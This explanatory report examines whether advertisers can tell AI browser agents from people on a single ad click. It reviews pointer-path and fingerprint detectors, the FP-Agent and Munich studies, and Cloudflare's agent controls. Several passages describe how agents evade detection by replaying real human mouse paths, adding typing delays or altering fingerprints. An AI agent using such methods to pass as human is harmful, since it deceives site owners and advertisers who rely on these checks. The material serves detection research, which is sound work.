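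### Three clicks on the accounting firm's ad

Suppose a user needs a tax return, and an agent opens the accounting firm's ad to compare its fees. If only human attention counts, the firm shouldn't pay for the click, even if the ad leads the user to hire it. If a buyer's interest is enough, the click is valid, because a real customer asked for the comparison. The firm may well lose that comparison, but it takes the same risk when a person compares five accountants by hand, and it can lower its bid if too few clicks turn into clients. Zagorski's position seems more reasonable for this click.

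Now suppose the agent clicks on every result, including ten ads at $10 a click. The advertisers pay $100 between them for one possible client. Each firm has at least a small chance of winning the job if the user wants a complete comparison, but none if the agent is collecting prices for a database, which Zagorski would presumably call scraping. Neither the firms nor Google could tell from their logs which it was. A rule based on human attention avoids this difficulty by making all ten clicks invalid whatever the agent was doing, but someone would still have to detect that the visitor was an agent.

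Finally, the agent might describe the firm's ad and ask whether to open it, and the user might agree. Because a person has considered the offer, even an advertiser who insists on human attention could accept the charge. This click also fits the Council's phrase "human-involved" best of the three. It would still be invalid under HUMAN's current rules, because an agent carried it out.

Approval takes place in the agent's software, and the firm's server receives the same request with or without it. Agents may also ask for approval only after they have clicked the ad. Nitu and colleagues noted that Operator, for example, paused for confirmation at logins, purchases and subscriptions. The ad click has usually happened by then. To charge only for approved clicks, an ad company would need a record of the approval from the agent's provider.

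## Pointer paths and device fingerprints against scripted bots

Without a record of approval from the agent's provider, an ad company has to judge from the visit itself whether a person or a program clicked. Before AI agents were common, researchers developed two ways to identify scripted bots. One examines how the pointer moves to its target, and the other checks whether the browser's description of its device is believable. Unlike rules that count clicks, both methods can in principle work on a single click.

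### Measuring a hand movement

When people move a mouse to a button, they usually speed up, slow down near it, and then make small corrections to land on it. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, attribute this pattern to how muscles work. One set starts the movement, an opposing set slows it, and the low speed at the end makes the aim more precise.

In this invented pointer path, a person moves to an ad 320 pixels to the right.

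| Point | Time (ms) | x | y | Distance from last point (pixels) | Speed (pixels per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 500 |
| 3 | 200 | 280 | 30 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 300 | 360 | −30 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 320 | 0 | 50 | 250 |

Speed is the distance between two neighbouring points divided by the time between them. From point 3 to point 4, the pointer moves 80 pixels across and 60 vertically:

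distance = √(80² + 60²) = 100 pixels

speed = 100 pixels / 0.1 seconds = 1,000 pixels per second

The last column is the movement's speed profile, which climbs to 2,400 pixels per second and falls again. After point 4 the pointer doubles back at only 250 pixels per second, because the person overshot the ad and is correcting. The changes of direction, about 37 degrees at points 2 and 3 and 180 degrees at point 4, show how curved the path is. A pause would show up as time passing with little or no change in position.

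Path efficiency measures how direct the route was. *Head-mouse* (2020), a paper about a cursor that people control by tilting their heads, defines it as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled:

path efficiency = 320 / (50 + 240 + 100 + 50) = 320 / 440 ≈ 0.73

A crude script might cover the same 320 pixels in a straight line at a steady 640 pixels per second, giving a path efficiency of 1. In the data behind *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), people solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep bots out) had an average efficiency of 0.55, while the paper assumed 0.92 for scripted bots. But people vary a lot and sometimes move almost straight too, so a detector needs several measurements at once.

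### How BeCAPTCHA-Mouse told people from programs

Acien and colleagues took their human movements from an earlier experiment in which 58 people repeatedly clicked eight buttons in turn for at least a month. The buttons were placed so that the movements between them differed in length and direction. They used about 5,000 of the recorded movements, each running from one click to the next.

They then created 10,000 synthetic paths. Half followed simple mathematical curves, in nine combinations of shape and speed profile. The other half came from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other is trained to detect them.

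To compare the two groups, Acien and colleagues used a model from research on hand movements. It treats a movement as several overlapping strokes, each with its own burst of speed. The speed of one stroke at time *t* is

v(t) = D / (σ√(2π) (t − t₀)) × exp(−(ln(t − t₀) − μ)² / (2σ²))

*D* is the distance the stroke covers and *t₀* is when it starts, while *μ* and *σ* determine how late its peak comes and how far it spreads. The curve rises quickly and falls more slowly. Software looks for the set of strokes whose speeds add up to the recorded profile. For a typical human movement, it finds large strokes at the beginning and small ones at the end, where the person makes corrections. When the researchers applied the model to a synthetic straight path, the strokes were wider and more symmetrical.

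Each stroke also has a starting and a finishing angle, which makes six numbers per stroke. The researchers took the highest, lowest and average value of each number in each half of the movement. These values and the number of strokes gave 37 measurements per path. They used 70% of the paths to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on the rest.

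Acien and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, the share of all paths, human and synthetic, that the classifier labelled correctly. Averaged over the eight movements, accuracy was 98–99% when the synthetic paths were straight and 92–95% when they were curved. The researchers considered the speed profile the most important factor, and noted that synthetic paths that sped up and then slowed down were misclassified as human up to 17% of the time. But judging by their accuracy figures, shape seems to have mattered more, since even straight paths with that speed profile were easy to detect. The neural network's fakes looked very realistic to the researchers, but the classifier was about 98% accurate on them.

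Six simple measurements from an earlier study, including duration, average speed and a version of path efficiency, did better than the stroke model's 37 measurements on nine of the ten kinds of synthetic path. Using both sets together worked best. With all kinds of synthetic path mixed together, a random forest using both sets reached 98.7% accuracy, with a detection rate of 99.0% and a precision of 98.8%.

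The paper gives no false alarm rate, but the test used equal numbers of human and synthetic paths, so it can be worked out. Out of 100 synthetic paths, the detector flags 99. If those make up 98.8% of everything it flags, it must also flag about 1.2 of the 100 human paths:

99 / 0.988 − 99 ≈ 1.2

### Why 98.7% is a flattering figure

The detector's training data included the same kinds of fakes as its test data. When Acien and colleagues trained a different classifier only on human movements, to reject anything unusual, its accuracy was only 60–66%, depending on the measurements. Guessing would be 50% accurate on an equal mix. A similar classifier also trained on synthetic paths reached 90–98%. Much of the detector's success therefore came from training on these particular kinds of fakes, and an advertiser can't count on a new kind of bot resembling the old ones.

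In a more encouraging experiment, a neural network was trained to tell human paths from fakes made by its partner network, without any examples of the mathematical curves. Its largest version still separated those curves from human movements with 90% accuracy. Smaller versions reached between 57% and 81%, so the ability to recognise unfamiliar fakes depended heavily on the design.

The human data was also narrow. Acien and colleagues split the movements at random, not by person, so the detector had probably trained on most of the people it was later tested on. Everyone used a mouse, and the researchers left laptop trackpads to future work. The data also had 200 positions per second, more than three times what Kang and colleagues' limit of one position every 16 milliseconds allows.

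Short movements were harder to classify because they contain less acceleration, braking and correction. This is a problem for a script inside an ad's frame, which may record the final corrections but misses the start of the movement.

A bot can also replay a movement that a real person once made. *How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026) reports tests of synthetic paths and replays on two purpose-built websites. A random forest caught every synthetic path. It also caught most replays of movements recorded on the other site, because the two sites required movements of different complexity. Catching replays from the same site required another method, which compared each new path with earlier ones to find near-copies. This only works if somebody has stored the original, so it doesn't help much with a visitor's first click. The study concluded that no single technique was enough.

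### When a fingerprint contradicts itself

A page can read a device fingerprint even if the visitor never touches the mouse. But a single property is weak evidence of whether the visitor is a bot. Millions of people have the same screen size, and a bot can report that size too. A rare value may just mean that the visitor has a rare device.

Two properties that cannot belong to the same device are far more informative. Phones don't have desktop graphics chips, so if a browser reports that it is running on a phone with one, at least one of those details is almost certainly false. Someone who alters a fingerprint has to keep dozens of properties consistent, because a detector needs only one mismatched pair to spot the change. But the mismatch isn't enough to determine who altered the fingerprint or why.

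In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on traffic they had bought. They set up a honey site, a website built only to attract and record bots, and paid 20 services that advertised "realistic and undetectable traffic". They gave each service its own web address so they could tell which one had sent each visit. The site received 507,080 requests. It ran two bot detectors, the commercial protection service DataDome and BotD, an open-source tool from the company Fingerprint.

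Many of the requests contained impossible combinations of device attributes. Apple's iPhones have 12 screen resolutions between them, but the supposed iPhones in this traffic reported 83. Of the ten resolutions most successful at getting past DataDome, nine don't exist on any iPhone. Other supposed iPhones reported 32 processor cores or no touchscreen.

Some bots' browser clocks also didn't match their apparent location. One service promised visitors from Europe, and 99.8% of its requests came from network addresses in European time zones, but only 56% of the browsers had their clocks set to one.

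Venugopalan and colleagues partly automated the process of turning such findings into rules. They grouped related properties, such as those describing the screen, and looked for devices that appeared with suspiciously many different values. Then they picked out the impossible combinations. A second set of rules compared requests over time. Two requests with the same cookie should come from the same device, so the number of processor cores shouldn't change between them.

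The table gives the share of bot requests that each detector missed, first alone and then with the rules added. (The paper's abstract has the two detectors' starting figures the wrong way round.)

| | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 44.6% | 52.9% |
| With rules for contradictions within one request | 24.0% | 29.7% |
| With rules for changes between requests | 43.5% | 51.9% |
| With both sets of rules | 23.1% | 29.1% |

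The rules roughly halved the number of bots that got through. Nearly all of the improvement came from rules that flag contradictions within one request. These rules need no history, so they can help judge a single ad click.

The averages combine sellers with very different detection rates. Both detectors caught more than 95% of the requests from one service, while BotD missed every request from three others. Both detectors missed 97% of the 382 requests from the smallest service, and over 92% even with the rules. A fraudster could therefore try several sellers until they found one whose bots got through.

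The researchers also tested rules derived from 80% of the traffic on the other 20%, and detection fell by less than half a percentage point. But the same 20 services supplied both parts, so this doesn't show how well the rules would detect a new seller's bots. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that bots could evade the rules by altering their fingerprints without introducing contradictions, though they expect this to be hard. The rules also can't detect a bot whose fingerprint describes its device truthfully, as a local AI agent's usually does.

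### Whom the signals wrongly flag

To check for false alarms, Venugopalan and colleagues shared a separate version of their site with students at their university. The rules flagged about 70 of the 2,206 requests (3.16%). The researchers suspected that some students had been experimenting with tools that change the browser's user-agent string. Students with ordinary laptops and phones are probably easy to classify correctly, so the false-alarm rate could be higher among the general public.

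**People with privacy tools** are the only group below with measured error rates in these studies. The researchers sent 300 requests from their own devices using five such tools. Tor Browser hides the user's location by passing traffic through other people's computers, so the time zone often doesn't match the network address. The consistency rules and DataDome flagged every Tor request, while BotD flagged none.

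The Brave browser disguises some hardware properties to make tracking harder. DataDome flagged 41% of the Brave requests, starting after about the first ten from each device, and BotD again flagged none. Brave also triggered some of the rules about changes over time because it kept its cookies while reporting different hardware. Safari and two popular ad blockers caused no false alarms under the consistency rules because they block trackers without altering the fingerprint.

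These tests covered only a handful of devices, but they show a trade-off between catching bots and not flagging real users. BotD flagged none of the Tor or Brave users but missed more than half of the bots. DataDome caught more bots but also flagged many more Tor and Brave users.

A VPN, which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, can create the same mismatch as Tor. Cloudflare, which screens visitors for many websites, warns on its help page *Supported browsers* that VPN extensions may cause inconsistent network addresses and that protection against fingerprinting can interfere with its checks.

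Cloudflare's security tool has also blocked some **people with unusual browsers**. TechRadar's *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers* lists Pale Moon, Falkon and SeaMonkey among those affected. Each has few users, but according to Cloudflare, more than 100 small browsers share the traffic that doesn't come from the five largest.

**People on remote desktops** use a browser that runs on another computer, often in a data centre, so a website reads that computer's address and hardware. Their pointer movements cross the network before reaching the browser, which may make the timing uneven. An accountant working from home through an employer's remote system could look suspicious on all three counts, but neither *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* nor *FP-Inconsistent* measured how often that happens.

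Venugopalan and colleagues suggest giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. An ad company that sorts clicks afterward can't do that, and a person whose click is misclassified never finds out. If Google wrongly removes a human click, the accounting firm gets a free visit, and Google and any publisher lose their payment. If the firm's own website blocks that visitor, the firm may lose a client.

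Pointer-path checks also cause problems for people who leave no path to analyse. These include touchscreen users and many keyboard and screen-reader users, who move from link to link with keys. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft by the organisation that develops web standards, discusses Google's "I'm not a robot" checkbox, which recorded mouse movement and keyboard navigation among much else. It reports that people who navigated by keyboard often got an old-fashioned CAPTCHA instead, which many of them cannot solve, and that blocking cookies could have the same effect. W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page mostly went well, but the draft gives no error rates.

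**People with movement disorders** leave a pointer path, but an unusual one. *Real-life ankle submovements and computer mouse use reflect patient-reported function* describes a test in which people with ataxia, a loss of coordination, clicked on targets. They paused more often and for longer than others, and moved less smoothly. A detector trained to recognise simple bots might let them through, because their paths are even less like a straight line at constant speed than most people's, but one trained only on typical human movement might reject them.

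**Older people** may face a milder version of the same problem. *A Price-Per-Attention Auction Scheme Using Mouse Cursor Information* (2020) describes a classifier that used cursor movements to predict whether people had noticed a search ad. Its precision fell with age, which suggests more false positives among older users. The classifier wasn't built to detect bots, so its errors don't measure a bot detector's false positive rate, but it used the same kind of data, collected on search pages.

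An advertiser that treated every click without a pointer path as automated would catch some AI agents, but also everybody who tapped the ad on a phone or reached it with the Tab key. Wang and colleagues observed that these agents' pointers jump directly to the target.

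## The FP-Agent study: seven agents and 56 students on a test website

In a paper from May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested both methods on AI agents. They built a website that recorded each visitor's device fingerprint, pointer movements, typing and scrolling, and had seven agents and 56 students use it. They then trained a classifier, FP-Agent, to tell the visitors apart. It made almost no mistakes, but telling these visitors apart was much easier than judging an ad click. FP-Agent could use data from a whole visit, and it had trained on the same agents doing the same tasks, none of which involved an ad.

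### The website and its visitors

Three of the seven were commercial local agents: Claude for Chrome and the agents in ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. Two were cloud agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open-source programs that the researchers ran on their own computers. They left out Google's Project Mariner because it was still a test version and could not complete the tasks.

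The first task was to book a flight from San Francisco to New York, using a form with text fields, a date picker and drop-down menus. The second was to search a shop for keyboards, filter for those under $50 and put the first three in the cart. The third was to read a forum thread about AI chatbots and post a summary.

Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided equally among the tasks. Most visits took less than three minutes, though Skyvern sometimes took ten minutes to book the flight. As in *FP-Inconsistent*, the researchers used separate web addresses to tell the visitors apart.

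The students, all undergraduates at the researchers' university, did each task three times on their own computers for extra credit. That should have produced 504 visits (56 × 9), but Wang and colleagues report 546 and don't explain the difference.

The researchers turned the recordings into 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. There are so many browser features because each possible value of a property such as the time zone became a separate yes-or-no feature. The behavioural features summarise a visit, for example by the average gap between keystrokes or how much scroll lengths varied. If a visitor never typed, the researchers entered −1 for the keystroke gap.

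The researchers trained FP-Agent on 80% of the visits and tested it on the other 20%. It uses XGBoost, software that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

### What the scores measure

FP-Agent sorted visits into eight groups, one for each agent and one for the students. Its F1 score was 0.82 with only the browser features, 0.9994 with only the behavioural features, and 1.0 with both. The test covered about 1,500 visits, so the behavioural score corresponds to roughly one mistake.

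The browser score was lower mainly because FP-Agent confused agents with one another. ChatGPT Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use all had the same fingerprint on a Mac. ChatGPT Atlas ran only on the Mac and made up the largest share of visits with that fingerprint, so FP-Agent labelled all those visits as ChatGPT Atlas. An advertiser who only wants to know whether a person clicked could ignore these errors.

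For that advertiser, 0.82 may be too high. No student had the same fingerprint as an agent, but the students used their own computers and the local agents ran on the researchers' computers. If a student installed Claude for Chrome, the agent would normally share the student's fingerprint. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents could overlap in practice. To find out how much fingerprints help against local agents, they would have needed to record people and agents on the same computers.

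Fingerprints are more useful against cloud agents, because those fingerprints describe the provider's machines. ChatGPT Agent's browser always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Manus reported no fonts. Skyvern ran locally but also stood out, because it replaced some of the computer's real values. On a Mac set to Los Angeles time, it reported New York time and a screen larger than the real one.

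### How the agents moved, typed and scrolled

When an agent clicked, the website recorded one pointer movement, already at the target, followed immediately by the press and release of the mouse button. The students' pointers left a continuous series of positions leading to the target, so Wang and colleagues could calculate how sharply each student's path curved. The range of those angles was the second most important behavioural feature. This difference between agents and students may depend on an agent's version or set-up, since Kang and colleagues recorded Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moving the cursor between clicks.

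The most important behavioural feature was whether the visitor pasted any text. The table shows how each visitor filled in text fields. The gap is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Average gap (ms) | Average time a key was held (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typed | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | Typed up to 20 characters and filled in the rest at once | 9.5 | 11.3 |
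| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled in the field at once, but typed when told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 |
| Comet | Pasted | – | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Pasted | – | – |

At these speeds, Claude would type a 100-character sentence in about 0.15 seconds, while the average student would need about 22 seconds. The gaps between the students' keystrokes also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed.

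ChatGPT Agent's pasting revealed a contradiction like those in *FP-Inconsistent*. Its browser sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, but the agent still pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Cmd+V a Mac user would press.

A prompt can change these habits. In the forum task, the prompt told the agents to type their summary rather than paste it. Only Claude changed its method, which gave it a different fingerprint. Adding realistic delays may take more work. Browser Use's code specifies a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys, but the website measured an average of 5.3, probably because the browser processed several delayed keystrokes in a burst.

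The agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to a particular element in no measurable time, probably because they could find its position in the page's code. ChatGPT Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent made a series of shorter jumps, as if inspecting one screenful at a time, and Browser Use did both. The students generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, except for ChatGPT Agent, which exceeded the students on both measures.

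### Had FP-Agent already seen these students?

Wang and colleagues mention an "80-20 train-test split" but not whether they kept each student's visits together. If they assigned visits at random, as Acien and colleagues did with pointer movements, almost every student in the test was also in the training data. Take a test visit by a student who made nine visits. FP-Agent would have had no training data on that student only if the other eight visits had also ended up in the test:

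0.2⁸ ≈ 0.000003, or about 3 in a million

This could have inflated the browser and combined scores. The students' visits produced only 57 different fingerprints, so FP-Agent could have learned to recognise their computers without learning anything about people in general. It could also have learned individual students' typing and pointer habits. But the behavioural differences between agents and students were so large that it would probably have recognised new students as human, at least while they typed and used a mouse. Wang and colleagues have published their data, so others could repeat the test with each student's visits kept together.

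The students also used a separate version of the website, which protected their privacy by disguising their network addresses and turning off some scripts that collect identifying data. The paper doesn't list those scripts. If turning them off left any browser features blank only for students, FP-Agent could have used those blanks to distinguish students from agents.

Data from undergraduates at one university can't show how often FP-Agent would wrongly flag older people or people with movement disorders as agents. Even for students, the roughly 109 human visits in the test are too few to rule out a false alarm rate high enough to matter to an advertiser.

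### New tasks, new agents and shorter visits

Wang and colleagues tested FP-Agent on unfamiliar tasks. They trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, repeating this until each task had been left out once.

| Task left out of training | F1 from behaviour | F1 from behaviour and browser data |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |

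The behavioural scores fell because visitors act differently when the task changes. For instance, Claude typed only in the forum task, so a classifier trained on the flight and shopping tasks had no examples of Claude's typing.

The combined scores fell much less because a fingerprint doesn't depend on the task. But the training and test data certainly overlap here, since the agents used the same machines for every task and each student did all three. FP-Agent could therefore recognise computers from its training data when they were used for a new task. An ad company would also have to classify clicks from computers not in its training data.

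These scores combine every kind of error, so they don't show how often FP-Agent classified a person as an agent or an agent as a person. Some of the decline may again come from confusing one agent with another.

FP-Agent also had no category for unfamiliar agents, so it would classify an eighth agent as either human or one of the seven it was trained on. Wang and colleagues think some of the differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents. They could have checked this by training on six agents and testing on the seventh, but they don't report such a test. A familiar agent's fingerprint can also change, as ChatGPT Agent's did during the study.

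They also tested how much of a visit FP-Agent needed by giving it only the first five seconds of behaviour, then the first ten, and so on up to three minutes. The score based on behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished the task. With browser data included, the score levelled off after about one minute. In Latifzadeh and colleagues' experiment, the median visit to a Google results page lasted only 20 seconds.

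### What Cloudflare's free tools caught

The researchers compared FP-Agent with free tools from Cloudflare. They turned on two settings for blocking AI bots and sent each agent to do the three tasks. FP-Agent had identified all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished the tasks.

Cloudflare did block some requests connected with three of those six agents. For Claude and Comet, the blocked requests came from the companies' servers, while the local agent kept working in the browser. ChatGPT Agent also completed the tasks despite some blocked requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* had listed ChatGPT Agent among the first agents the company would recognise by a cryptographic signature on their requests.

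These settings are mainly for crawlers, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. Cloudflare's *Manage AI crawlers* explains that on the free plan, one setting uses the user-agent string to detect "well-known, self-identifying AI crawlers". The other blocks known crawlers that collect training data and some others that behave like them, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself.

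The free plan also has a general bot filter, which Wang and colleagues don't mention using. According to *Free*, Cloudflare's help page for that plan, the filter targets "simple bots from cloud hosting providers and headless browsers" (browsers that run without a visible window). Cloudflare targets "many sophisticated bots" only on a more expensive plan. The experiment therefore shows what a small website could expect from two free settings in early 2026. It doesn't measure Cloudflare's best detection, and it gives no false alarm rate because no students took part.

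Cloudflare has changed its controls since then. In July 2026, *Your site, your rules*, by the company's Lee and Becker, announced a setting specifically for agents that act on a person's behalf, including those that operate a browser. The setting is available on the free plan. From 15 September, new websites were to block such agents by default on pages with ads, because Lee and Becker see an ad as a sign that the site's owner wanted a person to visit the page. This could prevent some ad clicks by agents that Cloudflare recognises, but it can't always recognise them. A newer tool, described in Cloudflare's *Changelog*, shows which AI assistants log in or sign up on a website, but assistants that it doesn't recognise "appear as ordinary traffic".

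### What is left for a single ad click

Of the 50 behavioural features, 36 influenced FP-Agent's decisions when it used both sets of data. The table shows how many of these could be available when a visitor approaches an ad and clicks it once.

| Type of feature | Features with some influence | Available for one ad click? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and form filling | 14 | Not from the ad itself, though Google may record how someone enters a search on its page |
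| Scrolling | 10 | Sometimes on the page around the ad, but not from inside the ad's frame |
| Pointer and mouse buttons | 12 | Usually on a computer, but only the end of the path from inside a frame |

Six of the ten most important features involve typing or form filling, three involve scrolling, and one involves the pointer. Many of the ten are averages or ranges, which are of little use to a detector if the visitor scrolls once or not at all.

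But Wang and colleagues ranked the features by how well they sorted visitors into eight groups. Typing helps to tell Claude from Manus, which the accounting firm doesn't need to do. The pointer's jump alone may be enough to tell a person from an agent. If the agent in ChatGPT Atlas clicked the firm's ad as it clicked on the test website, a script on the page would record one movement and the press and release of the button, all in the same place. Even a script confined to the ad's frame would record that, and it would normally record several positions when a person moved a mouse across the ad.

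Such a rule would mistake some people for agents. A detector could exempt touchscreens, but it might still flag a person who scrolls the page until the ad is under a resting pointer and then clicks. Wang and colleagues didn't test a detector on single clicks, so they have no false alarm rate for a rule like this.

An ad company could also measure how long the visitor waited before acting. None of the 50 features covers this pause, and the test of shorter visits measured time from the first recorded action. An agent has to wait for its language model, but a person also needs time to read the results, so it is unclear how much measuring the pause would help.

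The advertiser has less data, because its records start at the landing page. If a local agent reads the advertiser's fees from the page's code and leaves, the advertiser may record only the customer's usual fingerprint, with no pointer movement or scrolling.

Cloudflare's newer behavioural detector, Precursor, avoids relying on single actions. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters argue that bots can appear "legitimate in short bursts" but that consistent human behaviour is harder to fake over a whole visit. They work for Cloudflare, which sells the tool, but FP-Agent's scores also rose as visits went on. A detector can't build up evidence this way from a single click. The pointer's jump might still identify today's agents, but a developer could remove that signal by making an agent move the pointer before it clicks, as some agents built to imitate people already do.

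## The Munich study: agents that imitate human movement

In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, published a test of agents that move the pointer like a person. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* reports that their detector caught every agent, including those that replayed real people's movements, but that detectors trained only on people and scripted bots classified many agents as human. Both findings depend heavily on the data. The human movements came from a set of puzzle games, and the researchers simulated the bots.

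### Testing agents on detectors made for bots

The agent was Anthropic's Claude, operating Chrome through Playwright, a widely used tool for automating browsers. It produced 1,025 sessions on ten tasks, none of which involved an ad. The tasks included filling in a form, logging in, searching Google and reading Wikipedia.

The researchers first trained four detectors to separate people from scripted bots, using 5,000 human and simulated bot sessions and none from agents. Then they ran the agent sessions through each detector. The bot score in the table is the detector's estimated probability that a visitor is a bot. A visitor scoring below 0.5 passed as human.

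| Detector | Agents passed as human | Average bot score of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 39.1% | 0.63 |
| SAINT (a neural network for data in tables) | 34.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost | 0% | 0.90 |

The simple neural network therefore mistook 401 of the 1,025 agents for people, while XGBoost, the software behind FP-Agent, mistook none.

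Choudhary and colleagues then added a third class, "agent", and trained three kinds of model on equal numbers of people, bots and agents. They repeated this ten times with different random splits, each time holding out about 154 sessions of each class for testing. In all 30 runs, the model identified every agent and never labelled a person or a bot as one.

### Why a missing class causes errors

A detector with two classes, person and bot, must classify every visitor as one or the other, even a visitor unlike any in its training data. Suppose the people in that data pause for irregular lengths of time and the bots click at fixed intervals. The detector can separate them by regularity alone. An agent's pauses are also irregular, because the language model takes longer over some steps than others, so the detector classifies the agent as a person. The agent's pointer may never have moved before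 a click, but the detector doesn't check for that because timing was enough to separate people from bots in training.

Choudhary and colleagues call this problem "architectural", meaning that two classes can't represent three kinds of visitor. But they concede in a footnote that a two-class detector would classify agents as bots if it were trained with agents labelled that way. The first detectors lacked examples of agents, and a third class matters only to someone who wants to treat agents and bots differently. An ad company might want to do so if it decided to charge for clicks by agents shopping for customers. An accounting firm that only wants to know whether a person clicked could use two classes if the training data included agents.

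XGBoost's perfect score also shows that a missing class doesn't always cause errors. The researchers dismiss the score as coincidental because XGBoost relied on gaps in the data, such as missing scroll events and missing pointer movement before clicks. But their own three-class detector relies on much the same gaps, which they treat as a dependable signal in that case.

Adding a class fixes the problem only for the agents in the new training data. As with FP-Agent, the classifier would still have to put an unfamiliar agent into one of the existing classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes open-set recognition, a field that tries to avoid this by letting a classifier reject unfamiliar cases. Rejecting the cases on which the classifier seems unsure isn't enough, because classifiers can also be confidently wrong, although three of the detectors in the Munich study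 were unsure about agents on average. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), a neural network that identified plant diseases from the gases they give off was more confident about two diseases missing from its training data than about those it had trained on.

### Five levels of imitation

Choudhary and colleagues next had agents imitate people more and more closely.

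| Level | What the agent imitated | Sessions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1,025 | 100% |
| 2 | Curved pointer paths and varied timing, produced by simple rules | 150 | 100% |
| 3 | Pointer paths from a neural network trained on human movements | 300 | 100% |
| 4 | As level 3, with small irregularities and more human timing | 300 | 100% |
| 5 | Replayed pointer paths of real people, with human timing | 524 | 100% |

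The only agents in the detector's training data were from level 1, so it recognised the imitators without having seen any. That is a harder test than the main one in *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, where the detector had trained on the same kinds of fakes. The researchers also kept the human recordings used for the replays out of the training data. The result for level 1 adds little, because about 70% of those sessions were in the training data.

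The paper puts the lower limit of the detection rate at 99.98%, with 95% confidence. To get there, it counts each of the 2,299 sessions ten times, once for each time the researchers retrained the detector. Ten verdicts on the same session are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If each session counts once, the same formula gives a lower limit of 99.8%, or 99.3% for the 524 replays alone:

0.025^(1/524) ≈ 0.993

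Those figures are still high, but they apply to one agent using one automation tool. Kang and colleagues found that agents differ in whether and how they move the pointer, so other agents could give different results.

### Traces of the software and traces of the model

An AI agent could be identified by the time its language model takes to choose each step, or by traces of the automation software that carries out the step without a person moving a mouse. A scripted bot may use the same software, so traces of the software show that a program is operating the browser but not that a language model is choosing the steps.

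The researchers had expected an agent to pause for more than a second while the model worked and then perform a burst of actions, so they designed four of their 17 behavioural measurements to capture this pattern.

To find out which measurements the detector needed, the researchers removed them one at a time, always dropping the one that affected the scores least, as long as the detector still caught every agent at all five levels. They had removed all four measurements of the model's rhythm by the tenth step. The level 5 agents already lacked the pauses in that rhythm, because the researchers had removed them as part of the imitation.

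Choudhary and colleagues concluded that the detector was picking up Playwright, the software that controls the browser. When a person moves a mouse, the device reports its position many times a second, and the browser passes the page a stream of movement events. Turning the wheel produces wheel events, and each click lasts around a tenth of a second, with slight variation. Playwright instead sends the browser a command to click or scroll. According to the researchers, the page then receives few or no movement events, no wheel events, and clicks of almost constant length. They argue that copying a human path doesn't change this, because the final click still comes from a command.

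Two measurements, the number of movement events per second and the variation in click length, were enough to catch every agent at all five levels without labelling anyone else an agent. The researchers also tried all 9,401 combinations of up to five measurements and found another successful pair, movement events per second and the share of clicks that followed a sudden jump of the pointer.

"Two" is slightly misleading, because the detectors in these searches also kept seven yes-or-no features throughout, including whether the visitor typed or scrolled at all. And the pair did much worse at telling people from bots. The paper gives an average F1 score of 0.904 across the three classes. Since the score for agents was 1, the scores for people and bots must average

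(3 × 0.904 − 1) / 2 = 0.856

An advertiser who refused to pay for clicks labeled as coming from bots or agents would therefore also refuse to pay for many clicks by people. With all 17 measurements, the models misclassified 0.7% to 1.5% of people as bots.

These two measures also wouldn't work on a single ad click, because click length can't vary when there is only one click, and the number of movement events per second was averaged over a whole session.

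Some of the reported values also raise doubts about how well the agents imitated people. At level 5 the agents were supposed to hold the button for varying, human lengths of time, yet the researchers attribute the agents' detection partly to clicks that hardly varied. The paper also reports a pointer-path straightness of 1, meaning a perfectly straight line, in every imitating session. Human paths curve, so replays of them should have scored lower. Either the curves never reached the recording, or 1 stood for missing data. In both cases the agents may have been easier to detect than the phrase "human replay" suggests.

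### Did the detector learn to tell recordings apart?

The human sessions came from Capycap's *CaptchaSolve30k*, a public collection of 30,000 attempts at three puzzle games that serve as CAPTCHAs. Players herd sheep by drawing paths, steer through narrow gaps, or drag shapes into a stack. The games recorded the pointer's position 240 times a second on a grid of 200 by 200 units. The agent sessions were logs of browser events on ordinary websites. Because different systems recorded the human and agent sessions, a detector could score perfectly by learning to tell the two systems apart.

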